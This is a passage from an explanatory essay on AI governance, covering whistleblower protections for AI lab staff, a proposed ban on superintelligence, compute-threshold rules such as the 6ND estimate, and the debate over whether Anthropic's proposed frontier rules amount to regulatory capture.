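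The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and to state clearly how staff may work with those evaluators. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, regulators may lose some of their best informants, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

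### Legal protection for people who report dangers

Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that fear. In the United States, they have traditionally protected people who report illegal conduct, which leaves a gap when something is dangerous but legal. Current and former employees of leading AI companies complained about this gap in a June 2024 open letter.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. The law bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable grounds for the concern but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. Big developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally.

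The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. It applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to an independent evaluator such as METR. Even if everything Korbak and Balesni say is true, this law might not have protected their contacts with outside organisations. They also describe those contacts as part of their jobs, so a court might not treat the contacts as reports of danger.

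The European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act in August 2026. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI employees nationally. Political pressure may have been quicker for OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman in October, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. Altman could ignore the letter, but he would have to comply with a court order to reinstate an employee.

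### Banning a goal or regulating a model

A law has to define what it protects or forbids. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines a research goal, superintelligence, in order to outlaw it. The bill would also outlaw systems that have certain "precursor" traits. Its sponsors need to include precursors because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce. But a list of precursors can easily cover products already on sale, and the libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

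A law can work even when what it bans depends on people's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical unless people intend it for a permitted use such as medicine or industry, so nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new poison. Inspectors also have lists of particular chemicals to look for. A ban on superintelligence could similarly combine a general prohibition with specific signs to look for. But people know what a chemical weapon does, whereas researchers still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. Companies could also stop naming superintelligence as their aim and carry on with the same work, much as researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" in the 1990s.

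In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is closer to something an inspector could observe, but it is a matter of degree. Programmers at every large lab use AI to write code, and some of that code trains the next model. The ban would therefore have to specify how much of the work AI may do, and METR needed eleven weeks inside one company to make an uncertain estimate of how much AI was contributing.

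Other laws depend on the size of a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's limit is 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A common estimate of the number of operations is

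C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the European limit but only about an eighth of California's.

Developers can calculate this number without deciding what intelligence is, which makes the rule much easier to enforce than a ban on a goal. But size only roughly indicates danger. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in three years and fall below both limits, although its abilities would be the same. The European Commission can therefore also designate models below the limit. A size limit still involves the idea of generality, because the AI Act defines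 a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality".

The AI Act also has rules for particular uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These rules apply whatever the developer's ambitions, so they cover a small company with a bad hiring tool even if it has no interest in AGI. For most people harmed by faulty AI so far, they would have been more relevant than a ban on superintelligence. California and New York add rules based on effects, with deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The recent consumer lawsuits against OpenAI also depend on what its product did.

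Rules about uses and effects are clearly better for existing harms, because a regulator can enforce them without predicting the future. They are weaker against an irreversible disaster. Someone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction has good reason to want rules that apply during training. For that purpose, a limit on size plus direct tests of dangerous abilities is probably more workable than a definition of superintelligence.

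### Is Anthropic asking for rules that help Anthropic?

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. It would let the government block risky training and would make a lab wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

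David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Companies can achieve this by winning over officials or helping to write rules that hurt their competitors. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025.

The charge is plausible for some of these proposals. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. An exemption for smaller companies, like the one in California's law, would remove much of the larger company's advantage. Anthropic has also hosted METR, so it would probably find an evaluator in the office less disruptive than some rivals would.

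The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it would make about as much progress in 90 days as it used to make in six months. The company with the strongest model would usually have to wait first, and its rivals could use that time to catch up. A leading company might still support a modest delay to avoid the ban that Sanders wants.

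Sacks's objection would be more convincing if he proposed a better way for the government to find out what the labs are doing. Without one, officials would still depend on what companies choose to reveal. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside labs would improve on this only if the evaluators could show regulators the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. If Anthropic could still decide what they passed on, Sacks's objection would be a good one.
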